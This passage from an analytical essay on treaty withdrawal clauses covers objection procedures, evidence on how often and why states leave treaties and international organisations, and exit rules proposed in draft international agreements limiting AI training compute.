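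A party that dislikes an adjustment has to comply or leave the protocol. Withdrawal takes a year, so even a party that gave notice on the day the depositary circulated the decision would be bound by the new timetable for about six months. No party has left, but the parties have always adjusted the timetables by consensus, so no government has had to decide whether to stay after losing a vote. The procedure was probably acceptable to the parties because it cannot add a new chemical. That requires an ordinary amendment, which binds only the parties that ratify it.

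| Procedure | Time to object | Grounds required | Who is bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whaling Schedule | 90 to 210 days | none | everyone except objectors |
| Health regulations (2024 amendments) | ten months for most members | none | everyone except states that reject |
| Ship safety | at least one year | none | everyone except objectors, or nobody if objections reach the threshold |
| South Pacific fisheries | 60 days | illegality or discrimination | everyone, but an objector may apply an equivalent measure |
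| Ozone adjustments | no right to object | not applicable | everyone |

### Do objectors stay?

Five states' choices over the whaling moratorium provide some evidence.

| State | Opt-out from the moratorium | Membership |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | objection still in force | stayed |
| Russia | Soviet objection still in force | stayed |
| Peru | objection withdrawn in 1983 | stayed |
| Japan | objection withdrawn in the late 1980s | left in 2019 |
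| Iceland | none until its reservation of 2002 | left in 1992, returned in 2002 |

Norway and Russia kept their objections and stayed. Iceland and Japan left when they had no opt-out, and Iceland rejoined once it could have one. This suggests that an opt-out can keep a dissatisfied member in a treaty. But Russia gave up commercial whaling in the 1980s and had little reason to leave, so the argument rests mainly on Norway.

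An opt-out also does not help a state whose complaint is about something other than a new rule. In 1959 Norway and the Netherlands left a convention that already let them object to any amendment. When Norway returned the next year, its conditions included the return of the Netherlands and an agreement on how to divide the Antarctic catch. An objection cannot create a rule that a state wants. Japan had the same difficulty in 2018, when it needed three-quarters of the votes to replace the moratorium.

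The depositary's list from the early 2010s shows 20 states that had left the whaling convention at least once, 12 of which had returned. Many of the 20 had no whaling industry to protect, so they probably left for reasons that an objection could not have addressed.

States seem to object less often when they have to justify their objections. SPRFMO's *Article 17* lists only three objections since its convention took effect in 2012, two by Russia and one by Ecuador. China also objected in 2023 but withdrew its objection before the hearing. Russia was still a member ten years after its first objection. But there are too few cases to separate the effect of the review from that of the organisation's small membership.

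### When an opt-out defeats the purpose

The moratorium helped reduce whaling even though a few states escaped it. *End Commercial Whaling* (2024), by the campaign group EIA UK, estimates that Japan, Norway and Iceland killed more than 44,000 whales between 1986 and August 2024, or roughly 1,150 a year. Japan alone had killed 5,519 in the 1985/86 season. Weaker demand for whale meat also contributed to the fall, but a rule that needed every whaling country's consent would probably not have passed in 1982. Japan killed about 40 per cent of the 44,000 under research permits, which required no objection.

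An objection does more harm when members share a fixed total. In 1995 the fisheries organisation for the north-west Atlantic set a limit of 27,000 tonnes for Greenland halibut and gave the European Union 3,400. The EU objected, as the rules allowed, and set itself a quota of 18,630 tonnes. If every member had caught its full quota, the total would have been 42,230 tonnes, 56 per cent above the limit. Canada seized a Spanish trawler on the high seas that March, and Canada and the EU settled the dispute in April.

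An objection does more damage when it comes from a country with a large share of the activity being regulated. Suppose ten countries together catch 100,000 tonnes of fish a year, two of them take 80,000, and the members vote to halve every country's catch. If the two large fishing countries object, the total falls only to 90,000 tonnes. If the eight small ones object instead, it falls to 60,000, although four times as many countries have opted out.

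An opt-out is least harmful when its consequences fall mostly on the objector. A country that rejects a new standard for lifeboats mainly endangers its own crews and passengers. Opt-outs are most harmful when each member restrains itself only because the others do. Suppose the members of the submarine treaty from the first section vote to lower the limit from ten boats to five. If one country with a large navy objects, its rival will almost certainly object too, and the new limit will bind only countries that never planned to build more than five.

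Inspections raise a similar problem. If members vote to let inspectors visit shipyards without warning, a state hiding a submarine has the strongest reason to object, and its shipyards are the ones the other members most need inspected.

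## Evidence on which exit rules keep members in

Norway has probably stayed in the whaling convention partly because it could object to the moratorium, but one country's choice is weak evidence about exit rules in general. Researchers have therefore counted departures across thousands of treaties and hundreds of organisations. These counts show that leaving is uncommon, but they are much less useful for judging whether exit rules are the reason.

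### How often states leave

Helfer compiled the first large count of treaty withdrawals in 2005, mainly from the records of the United Nations, the ILO and the Council of Europe. He found 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, against 32,021 ratifications, or about one withdrawal for every 21. States had left only 191 of the 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945, or 3.5 per cent. Helfer still thought lawyers were wrong to treat exit as an anomaly, since from 1975 onwards a state had left some multilateral treaty about once every ten days.

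The exits are concentrated in a few treaties, many of them old. States had left 37 of the 265 treaties concluded between 1945 and 1949 (14 per cent), a much higher share than for recent ones. Old treaties have had more time to lose members, and some are obsolete. Leaving an obsolete treaty counts towards the total just as much as leaving one in protest.

*Damaged Relations* (Schmidt, 2023), a study of how withdrawal affects later cooperation, provides a second count. It uses the United Nations Treaty Series, the public register of treaties, for 1945 to 2010. The table also includes a count of departures from international organisations, which von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, take from their 2025 book.

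| Count | Period | Withdrawals | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helfer, multilateral treaties | 1945–2004 | 1,547 | 32,021 ratifications (4.8 per cent) |
| Schmidt, all withdrawals | 1945–2010 | 1,430 | 74,255 ratifications (1.9 per cent) |
| Schmidt, unilateral exits only | 1945–2010 | 572 | 74,255 ratifications (0.8 per cent) |
| von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, international organisations | 1914–2022 | 387 | 534 organisations |

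Much of the difference comes from definitions. Schmidt calls an exit unilateral when one state leaves and the others remain bound, which excludes cases such as the Warsaw Pact, whose members dissolved it together in 1991. Helfer counts every withdrawal, including those in which a state replaces an old labour convention with a newer one. He also added records from outside the UN register, which may be why he found more withdrawals in a shorter period.

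The ratification totals are harder to reconcile. Helfer's data show fewer than 4,500 ratifications in any five-year period, so six more years cannot explain a gap of 42,000. The two scholars must have included different treaties or counted different acts as ratifications. Both percentages are therefore only rough guides to how often states leave.

Any single total of exits also mixes decisions with different causes. Bang-Jensen argues in *Principled and Pragmatic Exit* that exits follow two patterns, one pragmatic and one principled.

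Another limit of Helfer's count is that it excludes every departure from a treaty with no exit clause, and every notice that a state revoked before it took effect. It therefore omits North Korea's attempt to leave the human rights covenant and Indonesia's year outside the United Nations. Because of the first exclusion, the data cannot show whether the lack of an exit clause keeps members in. If the 5,416 treaties include some without a clause, the figure of 3.5 per cent is also too low for those that have one. If 60 per cent of them have a clause, the share Koremenos and Nau found in their much smaller sample, the figure for those treaties would be nearly 6 per cent.

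### What predicts an exit

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas have done the most work on why states leave international organisations. They counted 387 withdrawals, or three or four a year, with no recent rise even though the number of organisations has grown. They searched mainly news reports, which probably cover a great power leaving UNESCO more reliably than a small state leaving a fisheries commission.

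In their view, withdrawal is usually a late move in a negotiation, after attempts to change the organisation from inside have failed. States are most likely to leave when their preferences have drifted away from the other members' or when their power is declining, since a declining state will have less leverage if it waits. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024), in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, summarise their earlier statistical work, which also found that one departure makes others more likely. According to the 2026 brief, however, contagion between countries is not the norm, and clusters tend to form when geopolitical turmoil or a change at home leads one country to leave several organisations.

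Scholars disagree about whether members are more likely to leave organisations with greater authority. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find no link between an organisation's authority and withdrawals. They cite Dijkstra and Ghassim, who also found no link, and Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild, who did find more withdrawals from organisations with greater authority.

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas left exit clauses out of their 2019 statistical analysis because nobody had coded them for enough organisations. They could show that a state at odds with the other members was more likely to leave, but not whether a longer notice period would have kept it in.

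Their evidence on threats is more relevant. They estimate that governments carry out only about 10 per cent of their threats to withdraw. In 2018, for example, the United States announced that it would leave the Universal Postal Union, which sets the rules for international mail. It obtained lower costs and cancelled its departure before the waiting period ended. The notice period evidently helped by giving members time to reach a deal. But many of the other threats may have been bluffs that governments never intended to carry out, whatever the exit rules, and the estimate also depends on which remarks count as threats.

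Treaties may also last for reasons unrelated to their final clauses. Nzelibe (2018), in *The Breakdown of International Treaties*, argues that treaties are most fragile when they faced no domestic opposition at the start. Investment treaties usually passed through national legislatures with little resistance, so no interest group that had already fought for them was ready to defend them when tribunals began to rule against governments. Trade agreements, by contrast, set exporters against protected industries, and the exporters who won had strong reasons to keep their gains. Each government also knew that its partners could retaliate by raising tariffs.

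The World Trade Organization lets a member leave on six months' notice, while many investment treaties bar exit for ten years or more and then protect existing investors for another ten or twenty. Yet governments have left investment treaties far more readily. This does not show that strict exit clauses drive states out, because domestic groups may explain some of the difference, as Nzelibe argues. Nzelibe compares only a few selected bodies of law and does not measure how much these groups explain, but the comparison is a reason for caution about crediting or blaming exit clauses for whether states stay.

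### What follows an exit

If leaving a treaty damages a state's other relationships, fear of that damage might keep members in regardless of the exit rule. To measure the damage, Schmidt counted how many treaties each state ratified per year that the departing state already belonged to, and compared these counts after each exit for the treaty's other parties and for similar states that had never joined it. The study used only the 222 first unilateral exits, because later ones might have been reactions to an earlier departure.

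Before the exit, the two groups joined treaties with the departing state at similar rates. Afterwards, the abandoned partners joined 7.9 per cent fewer over seven years, relative to the outsiders. For a treaty with 25 members, that means about 339 ratifications instead of the expected 368. The outsiders did not change their behaviour. If relations had already been souring, the drop should have begun before the exit, but Schmidt tested for this and found no sign of it.

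The penalty seems real but small, at roughly one fewer ratification per partner over seven years. A government that badly wants to leave would probably accept it. Some exits may lead to larger losses than the average suggests, because the register includes many exits that hardly anyone noticed. Schmidt found a greater effect when an exit attracted more public attention, and the effect spread to other subjects only after exits from economic or security treaties. Only nine of the 222 exits were from security treaties, so the result is weak evidence about arms control.

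In all but two of the 222 cases, the timing of the exit matched the treaty's withdrawal clause. The study therefore measures the consequences of leaving by the rules and cannot show how much worse the consequences of breaking them are. Helfer expected a state that follows the procedure to lose little standing. The behaviour of outsiders fits this expectation better than the behaviour of the remaining treaty partners.

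Withdrawals could also harm the remaining members by causing the organisation to collapse. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) studied 532 organisations from 1909 to 2014, 136 of which ceased to operate. They used a survival model to estimate how withdrawals changed an organisation's risk of ceasing to operate in each period. Neither an ordinary withdrawal nor the number of members leaving at once made a clear difference to that risk the following year.

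When a founding member left, however, the organisation's risk of ceasing to exist was about five times as high. The departure may not be the cause, since founders tend to leave organisations that have already failed. The United States and Brazil, both founders of the International Tin Council, declined to join its new agreement in 1982, when demand for tin was falling. The council could not keep the price up and ceased to exist in 1990, which might well have happened even if both countries had stayed.

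The article also reports that organisations were less likely to die after an economically powerful member left. But the estimate is so extreme that it implies death in the following year was practically impossible. Statistical models tend to produce such estimates when a group has no deaths in the period examined. Of the 51 organisations that lost a powerful member, five eventually died, and this simple count is a better guide than the estimate.

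Many members that leave later return: 40 per cent according to the 2024 article, and about half according to the 2026 brief. The United States left 12 organisations between 1919 and 2011 and rejoined six. Neither publication tests whether easier exit or re-entry rules make a return more likely. CNAS (2026) argues that American foreign relations become unstable when presidents can leave and rejoin major agreements at will.

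### Why a low exit rate proves little

Negotiators' reasons for choosing an exit clause may also affect whether members leave, which researchers call the selection problem. Even if researchers found that members leave treaties with strict exit rules half as often as treaties with lenient ones, the strict rules might not be the cause, so the finding alone would not justify recommending them.

The bias can make strict clauses look either more or less effective than they are. States that value a treaty highly may accept a strict clause because they have no plans to leave. These states would stay under any rule, but the clause would appear to keep them in. States may also insist on a strict clause because they distrust their partners, as Huikuri and Shim found in investment treaties with less democratic governments. Many members may then leave even if the clause deters some exits.

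A hypothetical example shows how far the comparison can mislead. Within ten years, 2 of every 100 "steady" states and 20 of every 100 "wavering" states would leave a treaty with a lenient clause. The example assumes that a strict clause prevents half of all exits.

| Who gets the strict clause | Exits under the strict clause | Exits under the lenient clause | Apparent effect of strictness |
|---|---|---|---|
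| Steady states | 1 of 100 | 20 of 100 | prevents 95 per cent of exits |
| Wavering states | 10 of 100 | 2 of 100 | makes exits five times as common |

The clause has the same effect in both rows. The comparison goes wrong because it adds two things together:

*Observed difference = effect of the clause + difference that would have existed anyway*

In the first row, the strict treaties have 19 fewer exits. The clause accounts for 1 of the 19, because 2 steady states would have left without it and 1 left with it. The other 18 arise because steady states were the ones that chose the clause. In the second row, the clause prevents 10 exits, but without it the wavering states would have had 18 more exits than the steady ones, so the strict treaties still have 8 more.

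The type of government can also create a misleading link between easy exit clauses and withdrawals. Democracies leave international organisations more often than other states, according to earlier research that Huikuri and Shim cite. Democracies also have reason to prefer flexible clauses, because their policies change with elections. Treaties among democracies could therefore have both easier exit clauses and more withdrawals without the clauses causing the withdrawals.

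A strict clause may also keep some states from joining. The treaty would then look stable partly because the states most likely to leave never joined. Peacock and colleagues found that states more readily signed environmental agreements with long notice periods, which does not support this concern. But the study measured signatures, which normally precede ratification and do not yet make a state a party. It did not track whether the signatories stayed.

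Lock-in periods add a simpler error. Members cannot leave during those years, so including them in the count lowers the exit rate even if every member leaves as soon as the period ends. It is more useful to count how many members leave once they are free to.

### Studies that could isolate the clause

Better evidence would come from cases in which the exit rule changed for reasons unrelated to members' wish to leave. One promising case is the ILO, whose conference introduced ten-yearly exit windows in the late 1920s for conventions on all subjects. Researchers could compare denunciations of conventions adopted shortly before and shortly after the change. They would have to exclude states that moved to a revised convention, and the numbers might be small. But the choice of clause would at least not depend on how likely states were to abandon a particular labour standard.

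UNESCO also changed its rule. Its constitution had no exit clause when Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland left in the 1950s. The members then added one on an American proposal, as Helfer notes. The World Health Organization, which has much the same membership, never added one. A study could compare the two organisations' exit rates before and after UNESCO's amendment. But UNESCO changed its rule because states had left, so the rates may already have been diverging before the amendment.

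Another test is whether withdrawal notices bunch just after a lock-in expires, as they should if it had been holding back states that wanted to leave. The United States gave its first notice under the Paris Agreement on the first permitted day, as one would expect if the lock-in had delayed its departure. No other party gave notice when its lock-in ended, so there is no sign that the rule had been holding any of them back. With data on hundreds of treaties, researchers could measure the bunching and estimate how many governments changed their minds while they waited.

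Studying one government that leaves many treaties would also help. Between 1995 and 2021, governments unilaterally ended investment treaties in 176 cases, 121 of them by India, Ecuador or Indonesia. Each country's treaties had different exit clauses, but its wish to leave them presumably came from the same change of policy. If India tried to end all its treaties at once, differences in what happened next would be due more to the clauses and less to India. This could show how long each clause delayed exit, and whether any treaty survived because the policy changed again before the treaty's exit window opened.

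Finally, researchers could test whether governments that publicly threaten to leave are less likely to follow through when the notice period is two years rather than six months. They could combine von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's data on withdrawals and threats with Daßler and colleagues' coding of exit clauses for 264 organisations. The comparison would still be subject to selection bias, because a government may threaten more freely when it knows it has two years to back down.

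### Seventeen treaties compared

The table lists treaties roughly from the most permissive withdrawal clauses to the strictest, followed by treaties with no withdrawal clause. Years in force are complete years up to December 2026, and some membership figures are approximate.

| Treaty | Exit rule | Years in force | Members | Exits | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Monetary Fund | at any time, with immediate effect | 80 | about 190 | 3 (Poland, Cuba, Indonesia) | 2 |
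| Non-Proliferation Treaty | three months, with a claim of extraordinary events | 56 | about 190 | 1, disputed (North Korea) | 0 |
| Whaling convention | one date a year, about six months' notice | 78 | nearly 90 | at least 21 states | at least 12 |
| Mine convention | six months, longer in wartime | 27 | 166 before the exits | 5 | 0 |
| Open Skies Treaty | six months | 24 | 34 before the exits | 2 (United States, Russia) | 0 |
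| International Criminal Court | one year | 24 | about 125 | at least 2 (Burundi, Philippines) | 0 |
| Energy Charter Treaty | one year, then 20 years' protection for existing investments | 28 | about 50 at its peak | at least 5 | 0 |
| CERN | end of the next financial year | 72 | 25 | 2 (Yugoslavia, Spain) | 1 |
| Euratom | up to two years, extendable | 68 | 27 | 1 (United Kingdom) | 0 |
| League of Nations | two years, with all obligations fulfilled | 26 (to 1946) | 58 at its peak, 23 at the end | Japan, Germany, Italy and others | none of those three |
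| Paris Agreement | three-year lock-in, one year's notice | 10 | nearly 200 | 2 (both United States) | 1 |
| Montreal Protocol | four-year lock-in, one year's notice | 37 | nearly 200 | 0 | none needed |
| European Convention on Human Rights | five-year lock-in, six months' notice | 73 | 46 | 2 (Greece; Russia after its expulsion) | 1 (Greece) |
| ITER | ten-year lock-in, construction debt survives | 19 | 7 | 0 | none needed |
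| United Nations Charter | no clause | 81 | 193 | 1, treated as a pause (Indonesia) | 1 |
| World Health Organization | no clause | 78 | about 190 | Soviet bloc; United States and Argentina, both disputed | Soviet bloc |
| Covenant on Civil and Political Rights | no clause | 50 | over 170 | 1 attempt, rejected (North Korea) | none needed |

States leave treaties under nearly every kind of exit rule. The International Monetary Fund has kept its members better than the League of Nations did, even though the League's exit rules were stricter and any member can leave the Fund immediately. The Fund can lend to a member in a currency crisis, and leaving it normally means leaving the World Bank too. The League had little to offer a government that was preparing for war. This comparison suggests that what a state loses by leaving matters more than how long it must wait, though the two organisations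 differ in almost every other respect as well.

The treaties that no member has left, such as the Montreal Protocol and the ITER Agreement, provide little evidence that exit rules keep members in. The Montreal Protocol's lock-in ended decades ago for its early members, so it cannot be what keeps them in now. Six ITER members have been free to give notice for nine years, or 54 member-years in total. The Paris Agreement has lost about one member per 950 member-years. At that rate, the expected number of departures from ITER is 0.06, so the absence of any is no evidence that its terms work.

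The last three rows appear more favourable to omitting a withdrawal clause, since the organisations or depositaries resisted most of the departures and most of the states came back. But two of the three treaties set up organisations that aim to include every country, which gives those organisations good reason to make return easy, whatever their constitutions provide.

These treaties are not a representative sample either, because lawyers and journalists write about treaties that states leave. Fifteen of the 17 have had at least one exit or attempted exit, compared with 3.5 per cent of the treaties in Helfer's data. The results also depend on the date chosen. At the end of 2024 the mine convention had been in force for 25 years without losing a member, and its six-month notice period would have seemed long enough to keep members in.

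## Exit rules for an international agreement on AI development

No treaty yet limits how powerful an AI system a country may develop, but researchers have published several draft agreements. Their exit clauses borrow much of their wording from arms control treaties. The notice periods range from four to twelve months, and one draft would require a withdrawing state to give up its AI chips.

Governments had agreed on much less by late 2026. The Council of Europe opened a convention on AI and human rights for signature in September 2024. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries, including China, Russia and Indonesia, signed an agreement in Shanghai to found a World AI Cooperation Organization. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) gives its aims as cooperation, safety and development, with no mention of a limit on powerful systems. A month earlier,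 *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) had found that the planned body had a purpose and a host city but no specified budget or voting rules. In September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of major American AI companies signed an accord at the White House, but it is voluntary, according to The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026). The law on leaving treaties does not apply to it because companies, not other states, made the promises.

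### What the drafts propose

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds. Developers set the weights by training the model, which means processing a lot of data on specialised chips. Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge research ideas, so the main draft agreements limit the amount of computation in a training run, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations).

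*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a ban on AI systems that take more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Its exit clause closely follows Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), including the duty of a party to describe the extraordinary events behind its withdrawal. A party leaves six months after the UN Secretary-General receives its notice, with no further duties.

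In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) start from the same limit but make leaving much harder. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The United States and China would lead the agreement through an Executive Council. Every party would have to use monitored facilities to house any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

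The proposed agreement has no end date. A party may leave on the supreme-interests ground with 12 months' notice, and it does not have to describe the events that threaten those interests. During the notice period, it must help inspectors certify that it will be unable to build dangerous AI after it leaves. It must transfer its monitored chips and chip-making machines to a custodian that the council approves, or disable them permanently. After leaving, it can still face "Protective Actions" if there is credible evidence that it is working towards superintelligence. These range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on data centres.

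Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these duties go beyond anything they found in earlier withdrawal clauses. When the proposal appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026, they also conceded that the political will for it did not exist. Their paper draws on the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book's companion, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, has an almost identical exit article, but the draft treaty gives power to a new agency with a 15-member council, so an exit would work somewhat differently.

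Finke imagines an agreement limiting training, signed by China and the members of NATO. The limit would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. If the parties could not agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the limit by two years or let it end. A party could leave earlier because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

| | Duration | Ground for leaving | Notice | Duties on leaving |
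|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | no end date | supreme interests, with a description of the events | six months | none |
| Scher and colleagues | unlimited | supreme interests, no description required | twelve months | give up or disable chips, and accept continued exposure to protective actions |
| Finke | five years, possibly seven | extraordinary events | four months | none proposed |
| Council of Europe convention | no end date | none needed | just over three months | none |

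The Council of Europe's convention is the only one of the four that governments have adopted. A party can withdraw at any time, and the exit takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month notice period ends. A state whose notice arrived on 10 March would leave on 1 July. The convention can allow such an easy exit because its members agree to protect people's rights when they use AI. If one leaves, its own residents lose protection, but the other members are in no more danger than before.

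When the NPT's fixed term ended in 1995, a majority of its parties could extend the treaty for all of them. Extending the limit in Finke's proposal, by contrast, seems to require everyone's agreement, so a single government could end it after five years by refusing, without having to claim an extraordinary event. Finke suggests that if unanimity looks too unlikely, a chosen group of parties could decide instead. A government outside that group would then probably want an easier way to leave.

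### Where the four months come from

Finke derives the notice period from one scenario. A country outside the agreement, previously far behind, acquires enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre for them. The notice period should be short enough that members are free to respond before that country overtakes them. Finke bases it on the fastest construction of any leading AI data centre so far, which took about four months, rather than on companies' fastest plan for a one-gigawatt data centre (the scale of a large power station), which takes about 12.

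If a non-member starts building on 1 January and takes four months, it can begin training on 1 May. With a four-month notice period, a member that gives notice on 1 January is free of the agreement on 1 May too. But if the member's intelligence agencies take two months to detect the construction, it gives notice on 1 March and has to wait until 1 July. The notice period is short enough only if the member detects the construction at once. However, training also takes time, so a member with more chips could still catch up.

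Finke compares the four-month notice period with the 86 in Koremenos and Nau's data and puts it at the 28th percentile. An appendix on earlier treaties is less reliable. It lists the NPT's notice period as six months, but Article X requires three, so Finke's period is a month longer than the NPT's. The appendix also gives the Washington Naval Treaty a minimum term of about 14 years and puts Japan's notice at the end of 24 years, but Japan gave notice less than 13 years after the signing. Neither mistake affects the four-month figure, which depends on construction times.

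Finke also recommends omitting the withdrawal clause if no country outside the agreement could develop advanced AI, partly because of the naval treaty's "relative success". But Japan ended that treaty at the earliest date it allowed, so the treaty is better evidence for a long minimum term than for having no exit at all.

Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention, members would be presumed to have no right to leave an agreement without a withdrawal clause. Finke expects that they might then plead a fundamental change of circumstances if an outsider gained a realistic chance of overtaking them. That plea would probably fail because it covers only changes that the parties did not foresee, and negotiators familiar with this literature would have foreseen that one.

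### How much changes during a notice period

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. If that continues, quarterly sales grow as follows:

*Growth = 2^(months ÷ 9)*

| Period | Months | Growth in quarterly sales of computing power |
|---|---|---|
| NPT notice | 3 | 1.3-fold |
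| Finke's notice | 4 | 1.4-fold |
| Miotti's notice | 6 | 1.6-fold |
| Scher and colleagues' notice | 12 | 2.5-fold |
| Shortest stay in the Paris Agreement | 48 | 40-fold |
| Finke's five-year term | 60 | 100-fold |

Suppose a country always buys the same share of the world's new chips. In January 2030, the chips it bought in the previous quarter would take 200 days to complete a particular training run. By January 2034, a quarter's purchases could complete the same run in five days. An agreement that locked its members in for four years, as the Paris Agreement does, could therefore start with a comfortable margin of safety and have almost none left by the time members could leave, unless it also controlled the supply of chips or lowered its limits.

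Growth over the notice periods is much smaller, at 1.4-fold over four months and 2.5-fold over twelve. That difference matters in a close race but would rarely turn a distant rival into a leader.

The longer projections are less certain. Growth was about sixfold in 2023, and Epoch AI sees some evidence, though not statistically significant, that it is still slowing. If the doubling time lengthened to 18 months, four years would bring sixfold growth instead of 40-fold. The estimate also covers only new sales, not all chips in use. Epoch AI estimates that the total stock grew threefold in 2025, close to the 12-month figure in the table. Finally, the trend predates any agreement, and a treaty that monitored chip factories would change it, at least for chips that members made or bought.

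Finke points out that better data and algorithms would keep improving AI systems even under a fixed limit on computing power. Miotti's treaty therefore has its parties review the limit every year, expecting that they will have to lower it.

### Long notice or short notice

A long notice period gives the remaining members more time to respond. Scher and colleagues chose 12 months to give inspectors time to find and remove the chips. They also worry that if one country left to race for superintelligence, others would follow, and a short notice period would leave little time to prevent that.

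A short notice period protects members when a country outside the agreement is catching up, because they can respond sooner. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped development alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A 12-month notice period would then be twice as long as the American lead and could be reckless. If the United States and China both stopped, they think the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up, so a member that had to wait 12 months could still respond in time. The acceptable length of a notice period therefore seems to depend on which countries have joined.

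The two proposals also make different assumptions about what members can do while they stay. Finke assumes that members cannot reliably predict or prevent an outsider's progress, so they may have to leave to compete. Finke accepts that the four-month period depends on this assumption and might not suit a world with large-scale monitoring of computing power. In Scher and colleagues' agreement, members respond to an outsider together, by denying it chips, imposing sanctions and, as a last resort, attacking its data centres. A member that trusted this response would have little need for a quick exit.

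An agreement could set a 12-month notice period for ordinary withdrawals and a much shorter one if inspectors confirmed that an outsider had exceeded the training limit, though none of the drafts does this. The early Western draft of the 1963 test ban also tied exit to named events. Proof would be difficult, since a government might be certain of a secret project from intelligence that it could not show to inspectors. The agreement could instead let members raise the limit together until the threat had passed, so that nobody had to leave.

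Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, doubts that any such agreement would be stable, because a country that broke it and built a superintelligence it could control might gain an enormous advantage. Manheim suggests that governments publicly agree in advance to punish defection by more than the defector gains. But a country with a decisive lead might be too powerful to punish. Manheim answers partly that the agreement would also show a future superintelligence how to remedy the defection, which assumes that it would care what governments had agreed.

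### Giving up the chips

A notice period gives little protection if the departing state keeps its chips. According to the draft published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an H100 can perform 990 trillion operations a second. At half that speed in practice, 10,000 of them would reach the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over two days, while 16 would need four years. Breakout time, the time a state needs to do what the treaty barred, therefore depends almost entirely on how many chips the state has when it leaves.

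A country could cross the limit without building a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues set the limit low on purpose, and some models that existed in 2025 had taken four or five times as much computation to train. A training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take the same 10,000 chips more than six years, but a million chips could finish it in 23 days. Even a much higher limit would therefore leave little time if a country had very large data centres.

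This explains why Scher and colleagues want the chips gone before the exit takes effect. The clause allows a state to withdraw if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, and the most obvious such event would be a rival's progress towards superintelligence. But a state that withdrew for this reason would have to give up its chips first. It would then be less able to respond than if it had stayed, since members may keep monitored chips and use them for existing AI systems. The lawful exit would therefore be useless to that state, which might prefer to stay and cheat, or to openly stop complying.

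Scher and colleagues would probably accept the first part of this objection, because they do not want any country to be able to leave and build superintelligence. But the draft keeps the wording of the supreme-interests clause while removing most of its purpose, since a right that no government would want to use does not provide the insurance that normally makes an exit clause attractive.

The draft also leaves open what happens if the departing state refuses to give up its chips. If cooperation is a condition of withdrawal, the state would remain a party. If it is a separate duty, the state would leave after 12 months but be in breach. The United States and the World Health Organization have had the same argument over unpaid dues. The answer would matter more with chips, because other governments might be deciding whether to bomb a data centre.

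An exit by a great power would be harder to manage under the later of the two MIRI-linked drafts. The later draft requires the consensus of the Executive Council for a challenge inspection (a visit to a suspected site at 24 hours' notice), while the earlier one required only a majority of 15 members. MIRI's *Summary* describes the later draft's council as initially, and perhaps permanently, consisting of the United States and China. If China gave notice of withdrawal, it would presumably keep its seat for the 12-month notice period and could block inspections of its own sites. The United States would still have its own intelligence agencies, and protective actions do not need the council's approval in advance.

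Those actions have an uncertain legal basis once a state has left. The UN Charter allows the use of force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation, and the Charter prevails over other treaties. Scher and colleagues appeal to pre-emptive self-defence, but many lawyers do not accept that a state may strike before an attack is imminent, and training an AI model is not an armed attack. They also cite the sanctions on North Korea after its 2006 nuclear test as a precedent for acting against a state that has left a treaty. But the Security Council imposed those sanctions under the Charter, which still bound North Korea. It could not sanction the United States or China in this way, because each has a veto.

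Smaller countries would have a different complaint, about amendments. The earlier draft gave every party a veto over amendments to the main text, but in the later one an amendment takes effect when the Executive Council agrees on it. A country outside the council would have no veto and could leave only by giving up its monitored chips. In Daßler and colleagues' model, a state in that position refuses to join unless it would gain a great deal from membership or lose a great deal by staying out.

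Scher and colleagues expect that members would have access to AI infrastructure and that countries that stayed out could face sanctions. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) also treats access to advanced chips as a key reason to join. This incentive could work well for countries that import their chips, because other members can withhold supplies from a state that leaves. It would have less influence on a country that makes its own.

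### Limiting AI and building it together

Belfield distinguishes an agreement that controls chips from a joint project in which the United States and its allies would train advanced models. Leaving an agreement that limits development frees a state to do what the agreement restricted, but a state that leaves a joint project may also take technology with it, and the other members may have paid for most of that technology.

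Proposals for a joint laboratory differ on which organisation to copy. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes a partnership of "bridge powers" as an alternative to a world with two dominant AI powers, and cites CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) prefers Intelsat, which countries founded to own a global satellite network. The paper argues that people will use artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially any economically useful work, mainly for commerce rather than science.

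How much a departing member loses depends on whether the international laboratory publishes its work. CERN publishes its results, so former members can still use them, but a laboratory that sold access to its models and kept the weights secret could largely shut former members out. This would discourage members from leaving, but it would also give them a stronger reason to copy the weights before leaving.

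The most detailed plan is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which includes a draft treaty. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes, enough to take most decisions alone. The project would develop AGI itself, and members would promise not to train models above 10²⁷ FLOP without its approval.

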